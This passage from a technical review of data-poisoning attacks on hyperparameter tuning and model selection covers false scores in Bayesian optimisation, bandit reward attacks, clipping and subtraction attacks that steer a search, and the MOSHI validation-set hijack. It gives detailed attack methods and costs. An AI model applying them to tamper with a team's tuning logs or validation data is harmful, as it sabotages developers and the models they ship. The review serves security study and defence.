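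A much smaller falsification would have the same immediate effect. Any recorded score below 0 makes the whole neighbourhood less attractive than unexplored space, so the attacker needs to subtract only a little over 0.02 from the accuracy, by relabelling just over 100 of the 5,000 validation photographs. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) explains why Bayesian decisions can be easy to flip. The attacker only has to reverse the order of two competing options, not control everything the model predicts. In the paper's experiments on regression and hierarchical models, deleting a handful of observations was enough. Deletion would do less harm here, because removing the neighbour's only run would return its upper bound to 2.00.

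### No limit on the shift

Ezzerg and colleagues prove that one false score can move a Gaussian process's predictions arbitrarily far. Suppose all runs so far were clean and the attacker corrupts the next one, at configuration $x_c$. The new prediction at any configuration $x$ is

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x) = \mu_{\text{clean}}(x) + W(x)\,\bigl(y_c - \mu_{\text{clean}}(x_c)\bigr), \qquad W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, x_c)}{\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}(x_c) + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

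where $\mathrm{cov}(x,x_c)$ is the covariance that remains between the two values after the clean runs. The score $y_c$ contains the corruption $c$, so the corruption shifts the prediction by $W(x)\,c$. In the example, $W$ is 0.792 and $c$ is −3, which gives a shift of −2.376.

With a fixed kernel and noise variance, $W$ depends only on which configurations the team has tried. The attacker can therefore choose any target for the prediction and solve for the $c$ that reaches it. For example, the attacker can raise a bad configuration's upper bound above the best configuration's. More clean data usually makes $W$ smaller, but a larger corruption can offset this. If $W$ shrinks like $T^{-k}$, a corruption that grows like $T^{k+1}$ shifts the prediction by an amount that grows like $T$.

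The argument holds only if $W$ is nonzero and scores are unbounded. Accuracy is bounded, so clean data gives some protection. If the team already had a clean score for the neighbour, $W$ there would be only 0.021, and repeating the shift of −2.376 would take a corruption of about −113 units, a drop of 2.26 in accuracy, which is impossible. Recording a crash as an accuracy of 0 instead of 0.92 would still lower the tested neighbour's prediction by 0.019. That is more than the usual gap between leading configurations, but far less than the 0.73 by which the same crash would lower an untested neighbour's prediction. False scores do the most damage early in the search, when few clean runs surround them.

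### False lows and false highs

A false low score is hard to correct because the search stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. One honest score of +1 at the neighbour would raise its prediction from −1.584 to 0.931. But suppose the search has meanwhile found a configuration elsewhere with a well-established value of 0.5. With no new runs nearby, the neighbour's upper bound exceeds 0.5 only if the bonus is at least 3.4 standard deviations. GP-UCB theory prescribed about 5.4 for the fifty-run search considered earlier, which would be enough, but the bonuses people use are smaller. The default method of Google's tuning service, which has tuned more than 70 million objectives, uses a fixed 1.8 (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm*).

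The search can also return to the affected region from its edge. A learning rate of 0.013 keeps an upper bound of 1.56 after the false score, so the search will probably test it eventually, and a good result there raises the predictions farther inside the region. The search can recover a broad region of good configurations this way, but probably not a narrow peak, because the scores around the peak are ordinary.

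Rerunning the configuration with the false score corrects the error slowly. The surrogate in effect averages the scores of repeated runs, so after one false score of −2, it takes 29 genuine scores of +1 to bring the average up to 0.9.

Experiments confirm that false low scores have a lasting effect, though the experiments used several false scores rather than one. Bogunovic and colleagues ran GP-UCB for 50,000 evaluations on 100 configurations and lowered the scores of the best three or five to −1 until a fixed budget ran out. Regret kept growing linearly, so the search had settled on a worse configuration. On the synthetic function, the total corruption was at most 50 and the exploration bonus reached only about 1.6 standard deviations. The attack also succeeded on a simulated robot task where the bonus reached 6.6, so a large bonus does not reliably protect against repeated false low scores.

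In a test closer to the running example, Ezzerg and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of a ResNet, a common image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. After ten clean starting runs, a simulated attacker crashed about five of the next 140 as early as possible, whatever their settings. The software recorded each crash as an accuracy of −2. Across ten repeats, standard Bayesian optimisation often avoided the best regions.

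A falsely high score attracts more runs to the same region, and those runs can show that it is false. Suppose a configuration with a true value of −1 (an accuracy of 0.88) gets a recorded score of +3 (0.96). GP-UCB next tries a nearby configuration, where the upper bound is now about 3.6. If honest runs on both sides score −1, the surrogate still predicts 2.6 for the original configuration, so GP-UCB repeats it. One honest repeat lowers the average of its two scores to 1, and the search moves on. When GP-UCB is tuning a single hyperparameter, the false score uses up about three runs.

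Software that returns the setting with the highest recorded score will still choose the one with the false 0.96 at the end, whatever the honest repeat showed. Returning the setting with the highest predicted score solves the problem in this case, because the prediction takes the repeat into account. A false accuracy can exceed an honest 0.94 by at most 0.06, but a smaller margin is enough to make it the highest recorded score.

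Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, measured how badly false scores can mislead a search even without an attacker. They tuned models across many devices and made devices more likely to report when the current model did well on them. Some CIFAR-10 configurations had no errors on a few devices but performed poorly overall. When only a few devices reported, random search selected models with a 90% error rate, the same as guessing among ten classes. Because many scores in this experiment were too high, it shows how falsely high scores can get poor configurations selected, but not how much effect a single false score can have.

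Ezzerg and colleagues also combined the two kinds of attack on a standard one-dimensional test function. Their attacker reported scores of −10 near the optimum and 25 far from it, and GP-UCB had the highest regret of the methods they compared. We can't tell from this result how much of the regret came from the low scores and how much from the high ones.

### The record, the scale and the fitted settings

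With expected improvement, a falsely high score becomes the score to beat. In the example just given, the record is now +3. After the two unfalsified runs on either side, the expected improvement from repeating the falsified configuration is less than 0.000001, compared with 0.0004 for an unexplored one. So the search moves on without the repeat that GP-UCB would have made, and the false record remains. Returning the configuration with the highest predicted score no longer helps either, because the prediction for the falsified configuration is still 2.6.

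The false record also distorts the rest of the search. For example, suppose a promising region has a predicted score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With an honest record of 1, its expected improvement is 0.120, against 0.083 for unexplored space, so the search refines that region. With a false record of 3, its expected improvement is practically zero, below the 0.0004 for unexplored space. The search then favours the most uncertain configurations, since only they have any real chance of beating the record. A falsely low score has no comparable effect unless it is given to the run that would have set the record.

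Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2017), in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers*, tested a Gaussian process with expected improvement on random functions of eight variables. When they replaced 10% or 20% of the scores with random values, the search got stuck. They attribute this to the surrogate's use of every past score, which means that an outlier is never discarded.

One false score can also shrink the differences between honest scores when they are rescaled for the surrogate. BoTorch, the library that Ezzerg and colleagues used, by default subtracts the mean from all scores and divides by their standard deviation. Nine honest accuracies spaced evenly from 0.900 to 0.940 span 2.9 units after this rescaling. Adding one crash recorded as −2 reduces that span to 0.043 units. If the surrogate's noise level, which represents the variation between repeated runs, is still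 0.1 units, the whole difference between the best and worst honest runs falls within the noise.

Vizier's rescaling prevents this when the false score is low. It replaces all scores below the median with values that depend only on their rank, so a worst score of −2, recorded for a crash, has the same effect as a worst score of 0.85. A run the user marks as failed gets a value half the observed range below the worst one. Scores above the median keep their relative sizes at this step, and Vizier sets their scale by how far they lie from the median. With the same nine accuracies, one false score of 1.00 shrinks the gaps between the good, correctly scored runs to about a third of their former size. Song and colleagues designed the step to suppress extremely bad outliers, and it does not similarly suppress extremely good ones.

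The software may also refit the length-scale and noise variance, which the calculations so far held fixed. Suppose two configurations with a correlation of 0.8 have honest scores of +1 each, and an attacker changes one to −2. The resulting pair of scores is very improbable under the original settings. Halving the length-scale makes it about 680 times more probable, and raising the noise variance from 0.01 to 1 makes it about 2,400 times more probable. Refitting will therefore tend to shorten the length-scale, raise the noise variance, or do both.

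Assuming a higher noise variance or a shorter length-scale limits the local damage from a false score, but makes honest runs less informative throughout the search. With a noise variance of 1, a lone score of −2 leaves the neighbour with an upper bound of 0.85 instead of −0.37, but an honest +1 raises the neighbour's prediction to only 0.40 instead of 0.79. Halving the length-scale halves the width of the region each run is informative about in every direction, so in a search over five hyperparameters the region's volume is 32 times smaller.

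The risk is probably greatest early in a search. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that this kind of fitting can give poor estimates when there are few observations, even when none are false. Vizier limits the damage by keeping the length-scale and noise within fairly narrow ranges.

### Other search methods

The table compares the methods when exactly one score is false and the software returns the highest recorded score. The entries follow from how each method works, and no experiment has compared them all under a single false score.

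| Method | One false low | One false high | What matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Can lose that configuration | Wins if nothing scores higher | Order |
| GP-UCB | Hides the configurations around it | Attracts a few runs, and may still win | Size |
| Expected improvement | Hides the configurations around it | Becomes the record to beat | Size |
| TPE | Can move one run into the poor group | Can hold a place in the good group | Order |
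| Successive halving | Can end that configuration's training | Usually corrected in the next round | Order |

Random search is the least sensitive to a false score. A falsely low score matters only if the best run receives it, in which case the team gets the second best. *Hyperband* (2016) points out that random search eventually finds the best configuration however irregular the objective is, but this assumes that no one has manipulated the scores. If a falsely high score exceeds every achievable score, random search will return the wrong configuration however long it runs.

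TPE, the Parzen estimator, uses scores only to sort runs into a good group and a poor one. *Bayesian Optimization of Sample Entropy Hyperparameters for Short Time Series* (2024) lists Optuna's default settings, in which the good group is the top 10% of runs, rounded up, with a maximum of 25. After 40 runs it has four members. If an attacker's false score pushes one of them into the poor group, the fifth-best run takes its place, however bad the false score is. The score of 100 that Ferreira and colleagues gave to crashed runs therefore did TPE no more harm than a score of 2 would have.

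A false high can affect TPE much more, especially near the start. After ten runs the good group has one member. With equal weights, that run accounts for half of the density from which TPE draws its candidates, and a broad prior over the whole range accounts for the other half. If that run is a false high, about half of the candidates come from around it. After 40 runs its share falls to a fifth, but it stays in the good group as long as its recorded score is among the best.

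*Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) describes a variant of TPE that takes the size of scores into account, weighting each good run by how far it beats the threshold for entering the group. If three honest runs beat it by 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015 and a false one by 0.060, the false run gets 53% of the weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting. Watanabe notes that this variant, unlike the equal-weight version, needs careful preprocessing of the scores.

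Early stopping makes false lows permanent. In the tournament described earlier, 27 configurations train for one epoch and the best nine continue. An attacker who wants to eliminate one of the nine only has to push it into tenth place, and after one epoch the margin may be small. Its training then ends, so no later score can correct the error. A false high wastes one of the nine places, but the configuration gets a new score after three epochs and will probably drop out then. A false high in the last round is never corrected, because no round follows it. Some software may also return the configuration with the best score from any round, so a false high from an earlier round could still win. The pseudocode for Hyperband in *MFES-HB* (2020), for example, returns the configuration with the best evaluation result.

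Early scores can also mislead the search without an attacker. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues point to unlucky random starting weights as one cause. When they tuned a network that generates images of handwritten digits, a search that discarded suspected outliers beat the standard one even when they had added no false scores.

The closest measured comparisons use random noise in every score. Klein, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Surrogate Benchmarking for Hyperparameter Optimization*, generated 1,000 artificial tuning tasks for each of three kinds of model, with and without noise. Noise hurt the methods that predict scores, including Gaussian processes and random forests, but not TPE. Gaussian processes still did best overall on these tasks.

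Kuo and colleagues found a sharper reversal with early stopping. They used only 1% of the devices for each score and added random noise to protect privacy. On all four of their datasets, the best method with clean scores was either Hyperband or BOHB, and that method became the worst with noisy scores. They attribute this to the many low-compute early scores that both methods rely on. The noise affected every score and had no target, so these results are better evidence of which methods depend heavily on individual scores than of how much one deliberately false score would harm the search.

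## Can an attacker steer the search to settings of their choice?

A false low score drives a search away from good configurations, but it gives an attacker little control over where the search goes next. An attacker who wants the image classifier trained with almost no weight decay, for example, needs false scores that make those configurations look best until the search ends. Researchers first worked out how to do this for a simpler problem, which has only a few options and where the score for one option gives no information about the others.

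### Attacks on unrelated options

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options and receives a noisy reward each time. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, can change the reward before the learner receives it, and wants the learner to settle on one inferior option, the target. If the attacker knows the average rewards, the simplest strategy is to leave the target's rewards unchanged and lower every other option's rewards until their averages fall just below the target's. A good learner soon chooses the target almost every time, because it now has the highest average reward, and after that the attacker has almost nothing to change. If the learner's regret over $T$ rounds grows with $\log T$, so does the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards.

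Raising the target's rewards would produce the same ranking, but the attacker would have to alter the reward every time the learner chooses the target, which is nearly always. Suppose a change of 0.07 is enough to reverse the ranking, and 85 of 100 choices go to the target. Lowering the other options' rewards requires a total change of 15 × 0.07 = 1.05, while raising the target's requires 85 × 0.07 = 5.95.

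Attackers rarely know the averages, so Jun and colleagues also designed attacks that estimate them from the unaltered rewards observed as the learner runs. They simulated a learner that usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. It chose the worse of two options in 6 of 10,000 rounds without an attack and in 9,994 with one. The attack also made UCB, the forerunner of GP-UCB that treats options as unrelated, choose the worse option in all but two of ten million rounds. Most of the total change to UCB's rewards came near the start, when a few large reductions made the better option look bad for a long time.

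If the attacker knows the number of rounds, $T$, in advance, the total change they must make to the rewards to control UCB can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{\log T}$. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes another attack that achieves this rate and proves the first lower bound, which shows that an attacker can't do much better. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) extended the strategy to learners that use information about the current case, such as which user is visiting a website. Their attacker replaces the reward of every non-target option with random noise around zero. This works against any algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero, and it is hard to detect without prior knowledge because the false rewards look like real rewards from a poor option.

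Relationships between options can protect the learner. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three options, described by the pairs (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The learner assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of the two numbers. The attacker's target is the first option, whose true average reward is 1. The other two pairs add up to (0, 4), four times the target's pair, so under any weights their rewards add up to four times the target's reward. If the target's reward stays at 1, at least one of the other two must appear to have a reward of 2 or more. The attacker therefore can't make both look worse than the target without also falsifying the target's own reward. Without the third option, the attack works, because the attacker can report rewards that fit the weights (−2, 1), which leave the target at 1 and put the second option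 at 0.

Wang and colleagues prove that an attack can succeed with little manipulation exactly when some permitted set of weights would give the target its true reward and every other option a lower one. Bayesian optimisation makes the much looser assumption that similar configurations have similar scores, which gives the attacker more freedom to alter them. But it is still hard to make the target region look best when it borders on better configurations.

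### Reporting scores from a different function

Han and Scarlett adapted the strategy to Gaussian processes. Their attacker picks a false function $\tilde f$ whose maximum lies inside the target region and reports its values instead of the true ones, so the corruption is $c_t = \tilde f(x_t) - f(x_t)$. The two functions agree inside the region, at least near the best configurations, so the attacker changes nothing there.

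Their main theorem requires the false function to meet three conditions, for some margin $\Delta > 0$ and some limit $B_0$:

1. Every configuration whose false value is within $\Delta$ of the highest false value lies in the target region, and its false value equals its true value.
2. The two functions never differ by more than $B_0$.
3. The false function has an RKHS norm of at most $B$, the limit on roughness that the search algorithm assumes for the true function.

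The theorem also needs a guarantee that the algorithm provides when nobody interferes. For any function within the roughness limit, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must try at most $N_0$ configurations that fall more than $\Delta$ short of the best. Then, with the same probability, all but $N_0$ of the $T$ runs land in the target region, and the attacker's total cost is at most

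$$C \le B_0 N_0 .$$

The proof relies on the manipulated scores being indistinguishable to the algorithm from honest noisy measurements of $\tilde f$. By the third condition, the guarantee covers $\tilde f$, so at most $N_0$ runs fall more than $\Delta$ below its maximum. By the first condition, all the other runs are in the target region and use none of the attacker's budget. By the second, each of the exceptions uses at most $B_0$.

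The attack therefore requires less manipulation as the algorithm's ordinary guarantee improves. If an algorithm stops trying bad configurations after 10 runs, the attacker needs a total manipulation of at most $10B_0$. An algorithm that takes 30 runs may require three times as much. Random search never concentrates on any region, so an attacker cannot steer it in this way.

For GP-UCB, Han and Scarlett combine the theorem with an existing bound on $N_0$, the largest $N$ that satisfies

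$$N \le \frac{C_1\,\gamma_N\,\beta_T}{\Delta^2},$$

where $C_1$ is a constant, $\gamma_N$ is the maximum information gain from $N$ runs and $\beta_T$ sets the exploration bonus. For smooth functions, this grows much more slowly than $T$. They also consider an algorithm that permanently discards any configuration whose upper limit falls below the best lower limit. Its bound doesn't grow with $T$ at all, so a fixed budget is enough to control a search of any length. Such an algorithm can also discard the true optimum for good.

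The bound is uninformative for a tuning run of 100 evaluations. On the scale used earlier, where 0.02 of accuracy is one unit, a best accuracy of 0.95 is 2.5 units above the prior mean, so $B$ must be at least 2.5. With a margin of one unit and the paper's example setting for its free parameter, the right-hand side at $N = 100$ is at least 166, so GP-UCB could make all 100 evaluations outside the region without violating the bound. The theorem explains why steering works in long searches, but whether it also works in short ones has to be tested by experiment.

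The conditions are also sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. The two functions could differ enormously at a configuration that the search never tries, which would violate the second condition without stopping the attack. Han and Scarlett consider the first condition the closest to necessary. Even without it, the search may already have settled in the wrong place by the time the attacker's budget runs out.

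### Subtraction, clipping and aggressive subtraction

Han and Scarlett propose several ways of constructing the false function. In the subtraction attack, the attacker lowers only the peaks that would otherwise beat the best score in the target region. One version subtracts smooth bumps, which can satisfy the theorem, and another subtracts blocks with vertical sides. The attacker must know each peak's location, height and width. Narrow peaks are the hardest to lower with smooth bumps, because halving a bump's width multiplies its RKHS norm by about 5.7 with the Matérn kernel used in the experiments, and the norm available to the attacker is limited.

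The clipping attack caps every score outside the target region at a level just below the best true score inside it. For example, suppose the best configuration has an accuracy of 0.95, the best one inside the target region has 0.90, and the margin is 0.02. The attacker reports every outside score above 0.88 as 0.88 and leaves all other scores unchanged. This lowers the reported score by 0.07 each time the search evaluates the true best configuration, for a total of 1.05 over fifteen evaluations.

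Aggressive subtraction takes the same amount off every score outside the region. The amount has to exceed the gap between the best value overall and the best value inside the region, which is 0.05 here. The table compares the two attacks when aggressive subtraction takes off 0.07.

| True accuracy outside the region | Reported under clipping | Cost | Reported under aggressive subtraction | Cost |
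|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Han and Scarlett class clipping as an attack for someone who knows $f$, and aggressive subtraction as one for someone who doesn't. Knowing $f$ matters less if the attacker can read each honest score before replacing it, as someone with access to the log could. They can then apply the cap run by run, and need to know only the best accuracy inside the region beforehand. If they guess 0.88 instead of 0.90, they cap scores at 0.86, which lowers scores more than necessary but still works. If they guess 0.93, they cap scores at 0.91, and configurations outside the region still win.

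Clipping breaks the theorem's third condition because it leaves sharp edges where the cap begins and can leave a jump at the region's border. The version of aggressive subtraction that Han and Scarlett tested also has a jump at the border. The theorem therefore doesn't cover either attack, but both worked in experiments, so an attacker can sometimes succeed without a smooth false function.

In the example, the search ends with a classifier whose accuracy is 0.90 instead of 0.95. Rerunning the winning configuration would confirm the 0.90, since the attacker never changed that score. Rerunning a rejected configuration would expose the attack only if the attacker couldn't change the new score. Otherwise, the attacker would report 0.88 again.

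Steering requires even less manipulation when the region contains a configuration as good as any outside it. If the best value inside were also 0.95, the cap would be 0.93, and the attacker would need to lower scores by a total of only 0.30 over fifteen visits to an equally good configuration outside. The team would lose no accuracy by choosing the best configuration inside the region.

### Results on test functions and robot pushing

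Han and Scarlett tested the attacks on eleven functions. Nine were synthetic, with between one and six dimensions, and two came from a simulation of a robot pushing an object towards a target. On functions of one or two dimensions, the search started from 10 points and ran for 100 steps. On the rest, it started from 50 points and ran for 250 steps. They ran each attack 300 times on each function, combining 30 levels of aggressiveness with 10 sets of starting conditions. They did not run the subtraction attacks on functions of more than two dimensions, because the bumps are hard to place when the function can't be visualised.

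They compared the success rate (the share of runs inside the target region) with the normalised cost (the summed change to the scores divided by the range of the function), without setting a budget. If accuracies in the classifier search ran from 0.10 to 0.95, the summed change of 1.05 above would give a normalised cost of about 1.2.

On most functions, at least one attack succeeded in some setting at a normalised cost of about 1 or less. This is small, since reporting the best configuration as the worst just once has a cost of 1. Clipping generally gave the best combination of success and cost. The subtraction attacks usually ranked between clipping and aggressive subtraction, with smooth bumps working slightly better than blocks. Aggressive subtraction had a higher cost but still worked well without any knowledge of the function.

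Setting the margin too small was a worse mistake than setting it too large. With a margin of zero, clipped configurations outside the target region look exactly as good as the best one inside it. GP-UCB then keeps returning to them, and the attacker has to alter the score each time without steering the search to the target. The bound for GP-UCB also suggests that too small a margin is worse. If the number of visits really were inversely proportional to the square of the margin, doubling the margin from 0.02 to 0.04 would cut fifteen visits to about four. Each visit would require a change of 0.09 instead of 0.07, but the total change would fall from 1.05 to 0.36. Beyond some point, a larger margin only increases the total change, because the cap also starts to lower outside peaks that were never going to be chosen.

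An attacker may not need to find the right attack strength in advance. In a small follow-up on three one-dimensional functions, Han and Scarlett made the aggressive subtraction attack 10% weaker whenever the search had chosen the target region three times running, and 10% stronger otherwise. This considerably improved the attack's results when its starting strength was badly chosen.

GP-UCB was easier to steer when its surrogate used the squared exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth functions, than with the Matérn kernel of the main experiments. It was harder to steer with a rougher Matérn kernel. With a rougher kernel, each false score affects a smaller neighbourhood, so the search explores more. In the main experiments, the kernel's settings were fitted to 100 or 1,000 true values of the function, which no real team would have. On three functions, Han and Scarlett also refitted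 the settings during the search, as tuning software does, and found no major difference. A few runs had unusually low success rates, possibly because the false scores produced kernel settings so misleading that the search became unpredictable.

### Regions that resist

The attacks needed more effort when the target region contained no peak of its own. Bohachevsky2D, a smooth function with a single maximum, is hard to attack even though it is easy to optimise, because its value keeps rising as the search moves through the target region and out of the other side.

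Suppose accuracy rises steadily with weight decay, from 0.86 at almost none to 0.90 at the border of the target region and 0.95 further on. The best configuration inside the region is then right next to better ones outside, so the attacker has to report a sudden drop at the border, from 0.90 to 0.88. But the surrogate predicts similar scores for similar configurations, so the unaltered scores just inside the border raise its predictions just outside, and the false low scores outside lower its predictions inside. The search therefore keeps testing the border, and the attacker has to keep falsifying scores. The attacker could make the drop gradual by starting it inside the region, but would then have to falsify the scores of the region's best configurations. Because the search is supposed to settle on those configurations, the attacker would have to falsify nearly every run. Han and Scarlett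 see no apparent way to meet the theorem's conditions in such cases.

Clipping is usually the best attack, but it did worse than aggressive subtraction on Bohachevsky2D. Han and Scarlett think this is because clipping turns most of the space outside the target region into a plateau, where every configuration scores nearly as well as the target, so the search spends a long time there looking for something better. Aggressive subtraction keeps the slopes, so most configurations outside the region score clearly worse and the search soon moves away from them.

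Levy-Hard1D is hard to attack for a different reason. It has many peaks, and the two highest both lie outside the target region, so the attacker has to hide at least two peaks. Steering the search took more manipulation of the scores than on the ordinary version of the function, which has a different target region. Camelback2D has two equally high maxima, one of them in the target region. On this function, the subtraction attacks did not easily reach a high success rate. The other two attacks did better but required more manipulation.

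In all these cases the attacker could still steer the search by manipulating the scores more, but a fixed budget limits this manipulation. Bogunovic and colleagues also tried clipping and aggressive subtraction in their searches of 50,000 evaluations. Both attacks caused linear regret on the synthetic function with a budget of 50, but neither did on the three-dimensional robot function with a budget of 100. Aggressive subtraction lowered each score outside the target region by 3 on the robot function, so the budget covered only 33 false scores, and GP-UCB had tens of thousands of unaltered evaluations left in which to recover. The attacks that succeeded on this function used up to 6 of the budget per false score, but none of it on mediocre configurations, because they lowered only the scores of the best few. These attacks control which configurations the search avoids, but not which ones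 it tries instead.

Tuning runs are much closer in length to Han and Scarlett's 100 or 250 steps than to 50,000, so an attacker is less likely to run short of budget late in a search than the robot result suggests.

### From test functions to real tuning

Han and Scarlett's attacker sees every configuration before acting and can change any score by any amount. That fits someone who can edit the log or the measuring code, but not a single hospital in a federated search, which can move the average only slightly, or an attacker who can only make runs crash. Accuracy's limits of 0 and 1 don't prevent clipping, because it only lowers good scores to believable ones.

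GP-UCB is deterministic, but making its choices partly random would not help by itself. The learner that chose the worse option 9,994 times also made random choices, and the attack worked because the attacker saw each choice before changing the reward. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can also steer algorithms designed for rewards set by an adversary, with small total changes to the rewards and without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. Randomness matters when the attacker has to commit to the false scores beforehand, because the largest change then counts against the budget on every run. In the clipping example, that is 0.07 on each of 100 runs, or 7.0 in total instead of 1.05, and the total keeps growing as long as the search lasts.

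The success rates are also less impressive because the target regions are large. On the six-dimensional function, the region covers 80% of the range in each dimension, or about 26% of the whole space. In the three-dimensional robot task, it covers about 17%. A goal such as "almost no weight decay" might be similar in size, because it leaves every other hyperparameter free. One exact combination of learning rate, weight decay and batch size would be a much smaller target, and these experiments are weak evidence that an attacker could steer a search to it.

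None of the eleven functions came from a hyperparameter search. Real objectives may drop abruptly where training fails, and some hyperparameters are categorical. A more uneven objective could help the attacker, because a target region with its own local peak is easier to promote, or could hinder them by adding peaks outside that region that they need to hide. Han and Scarlett expect no simple relationship between a function's roughness and how hard it is to attack.

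Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that earlier attacks relied on changing rewards in any round and by unlimited amounts. Their attacker instead adds a limited number of fake results to the learner's history, each within the normal range of rewards, with restrictions on when and how often it can add them. The learner still chooses the attacker's target in nearly all rounds. The closest equivalent in tuning is adding invented runs to the log or to a set of imported results, which requires no control over the team's own runs. The result covers a class of ordinary bandit algorithms and has not been shown for Gaussian processes.

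Other attacks leave the scores alone and change the information attached to them. Garcelon and colleagues alter the description of the current user, so that genuine rewards look poor for that description. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, do the same to learners based on neural networks, with an attacker that uses GP-UCB to balance effectiveness against the risk of detection. Someone tampering with a tuning log could similarly swap the configurations attached to two runs. Every score would still be genuine, but the surrogate would be fitted to false values for those two configurations.

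The nearest test on a real tuning task is the simulated sabotage by Ezzerg and colleagues, but their attacker did not try to steer the search towards particular settings. It crashed about five runs regardless of their settings, because nobody knew the best configuration. They used the same kind of attacker in a 36-parameter test, in which GP-UCB and its rivals tuned the controller of a simulated lunar lander.

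To steer the search towards a chosen region, an attacker would only have needed to know which runs fell outside it, not which configuration was best. The attacker could crash the good runs outside it and leave the rest alone. Each crash would discourage the search from testing similar configurations. With two hyperparameters, five crashes might steer the search away from much of the space, but with ten hyperparameters they would probably leave large areas unaffected. Testing this directly would take little computation on recorded tuning data, where every configuration already has a known score, but none of these papers reports such a test.

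## Can tampered validation data change which model is selected?

An attacker who edits the search log has to decide which scores to falsify and by how much, but editing the validation photographs once, before the search starts, falsifies the score of every configuration the search tries. Each score is computed from the altered data, so it is false even though the training runs are clean, the measuring code counts correctly and the log records those counts accurately.

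### One change to the data, many changed scores

A lasting change to the validation set adds the same corruption, $c(x)$, each time the search tries configuration $x$. An attacker with access to the log can set each corruption freely, but one who alters photographs can't, because $c(x)$ then depends on how the network trained with configuration $x$ labels the altered photographs. Careless tampering therefore changes the scores but rarely their order. Suppose network A labels 4,700 of the 5,000 validation photographs correctly and network B labels 4,680 correctly. If the attacker relabels 50 photographs at random, each network loses about 47 correct answers, and A still scores higher.

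To reverse the order, the attacker needs photographs on which the two networks disagree. If they find eleven that A gets right and B gets wrong (0.22% of the validation set), and relabel each with the class B predicts, A's score drops to 4,689 and B's rises to 4,691. But the attacker must know the two networks' predictions, or have similar networks to estimate them from.

Rerunning either configuration would confirm the false ranking, because the new run would use the same photographs. Every evaluation also adds corruption, so the total grows as the search continues, and guarantees that assume fixed total corruption eventually stop applying.

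If the team selects on accuracy, the damage is still limited. Altering a share $p$ of the photographs changes any score by at most $p$. The false winner's true accuracy (on the original photographs) is at most $p$ below its reported score, and the best configuration's reported score is at most $p$ below its true accuracy. The winner is therefore at most $2p$ worse than the best, or two percentage points if the attacker alters 50 photographs. Validation loss has no such limit, because one photograph on which a network is confidently wrong can greatly increase the average loss.

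### How MOSHI makes its samples

In *Moshi Moshi?*, Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues (2025) present MOSHI ("model selection hijacking"), which they describe as the first attack aimed at model selection. The victim trains a network for every configuration in a grid and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. The attacker knows the training set and can read and rewrite the validation set, but can't change the training set, the code or the selection rule.

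The attacker first picks a hijack metric, a property that they want the winning network to have as much of as possible. Petrucci and colleagues tried four:

- generalisation error, measured as loss on the original validation set
- latency, the time a network takes to process a set of inputs
- energy use, as estimated by a chip simulator
- the number of neurons that fire, which tends to rise with energy use

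A cloud provider that charges for computing, for instance, would profit if its customers chose slower networks.

The attacker then trains a generator to produce validation samples on which the unwanted networks do badly. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and can turn random codes into new images. Its usual training loss has two parts, the reconstruction error $L_{\text{rec}}$ and a term $L_{\text{KLD}}$ that keeps the codes close to a normal distribution. Petrucci and colleagues subtract a third term, $H$, and square the result:

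$$L = \left(L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{KLD}} - H\right)^2, \qquad H = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \alpha_c\, L_{\text{val}}(h_c, S_{\text{gen}}), \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{m_{\max} - m_c}{m_{\max} - m_{\min}}.$$

Here $C$ is the grid, $h_c$ is the network trained with configuration $c$, $m_c$ is its hijack metric and $S_{\text{gen}}$ is the set of generated samples. If three networks have latencies of 2, 4 and 10 milliseconds, their weights $\alpha_c$ are 1, 0.75 and 0. The generator gets the most credit for samples on which the fastest network has a high loss, and none for samples on which only the slowest network does.

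With a weight of zero, the formula also does nothing to keep the slowest network's loss low, so the samples may be hard for all three networks. Because of the square, training pushes $H$ towards the sum of the other two terms rather than as high as possible. Petrucci and colleagues saw $H$ and the reconstruction error follow the same trend during training, and the finished samples looked little or nothing like real data, so anyone who opened the files would probably notice.

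They tested a white-box attacker, who has the victim's trained networks, and a black-box attacker, who knows only which architectures the victim will try. The black-box attacker trains their own networks with those architectures, hoping that samples made for these networks also work on the victim's.

### What the success rates measure

The three tasks were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and Speech Commands (one-second recordings of 35 spoken words). Their grids held 180, 42 and 16 networks respectively, which differed in depth, width and learning rate. Petrucci and colleagues also attacked smaller groups within each grid, such as all the networks that shared a learning rate.

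Petrucci and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the selected network had a higher hijack metric than the network that would have been selected with clean validation data. The average success rate was 75.42%, and black-box attacks did as well as white-box ones. Each setting combined a task, a way of grouping the networks and a metric. The researchers report complete success in 22 of 33 white-box settings and 23 of 33 black-box settings, but their tables show it in only 20 and 18, although the average matches the tables.

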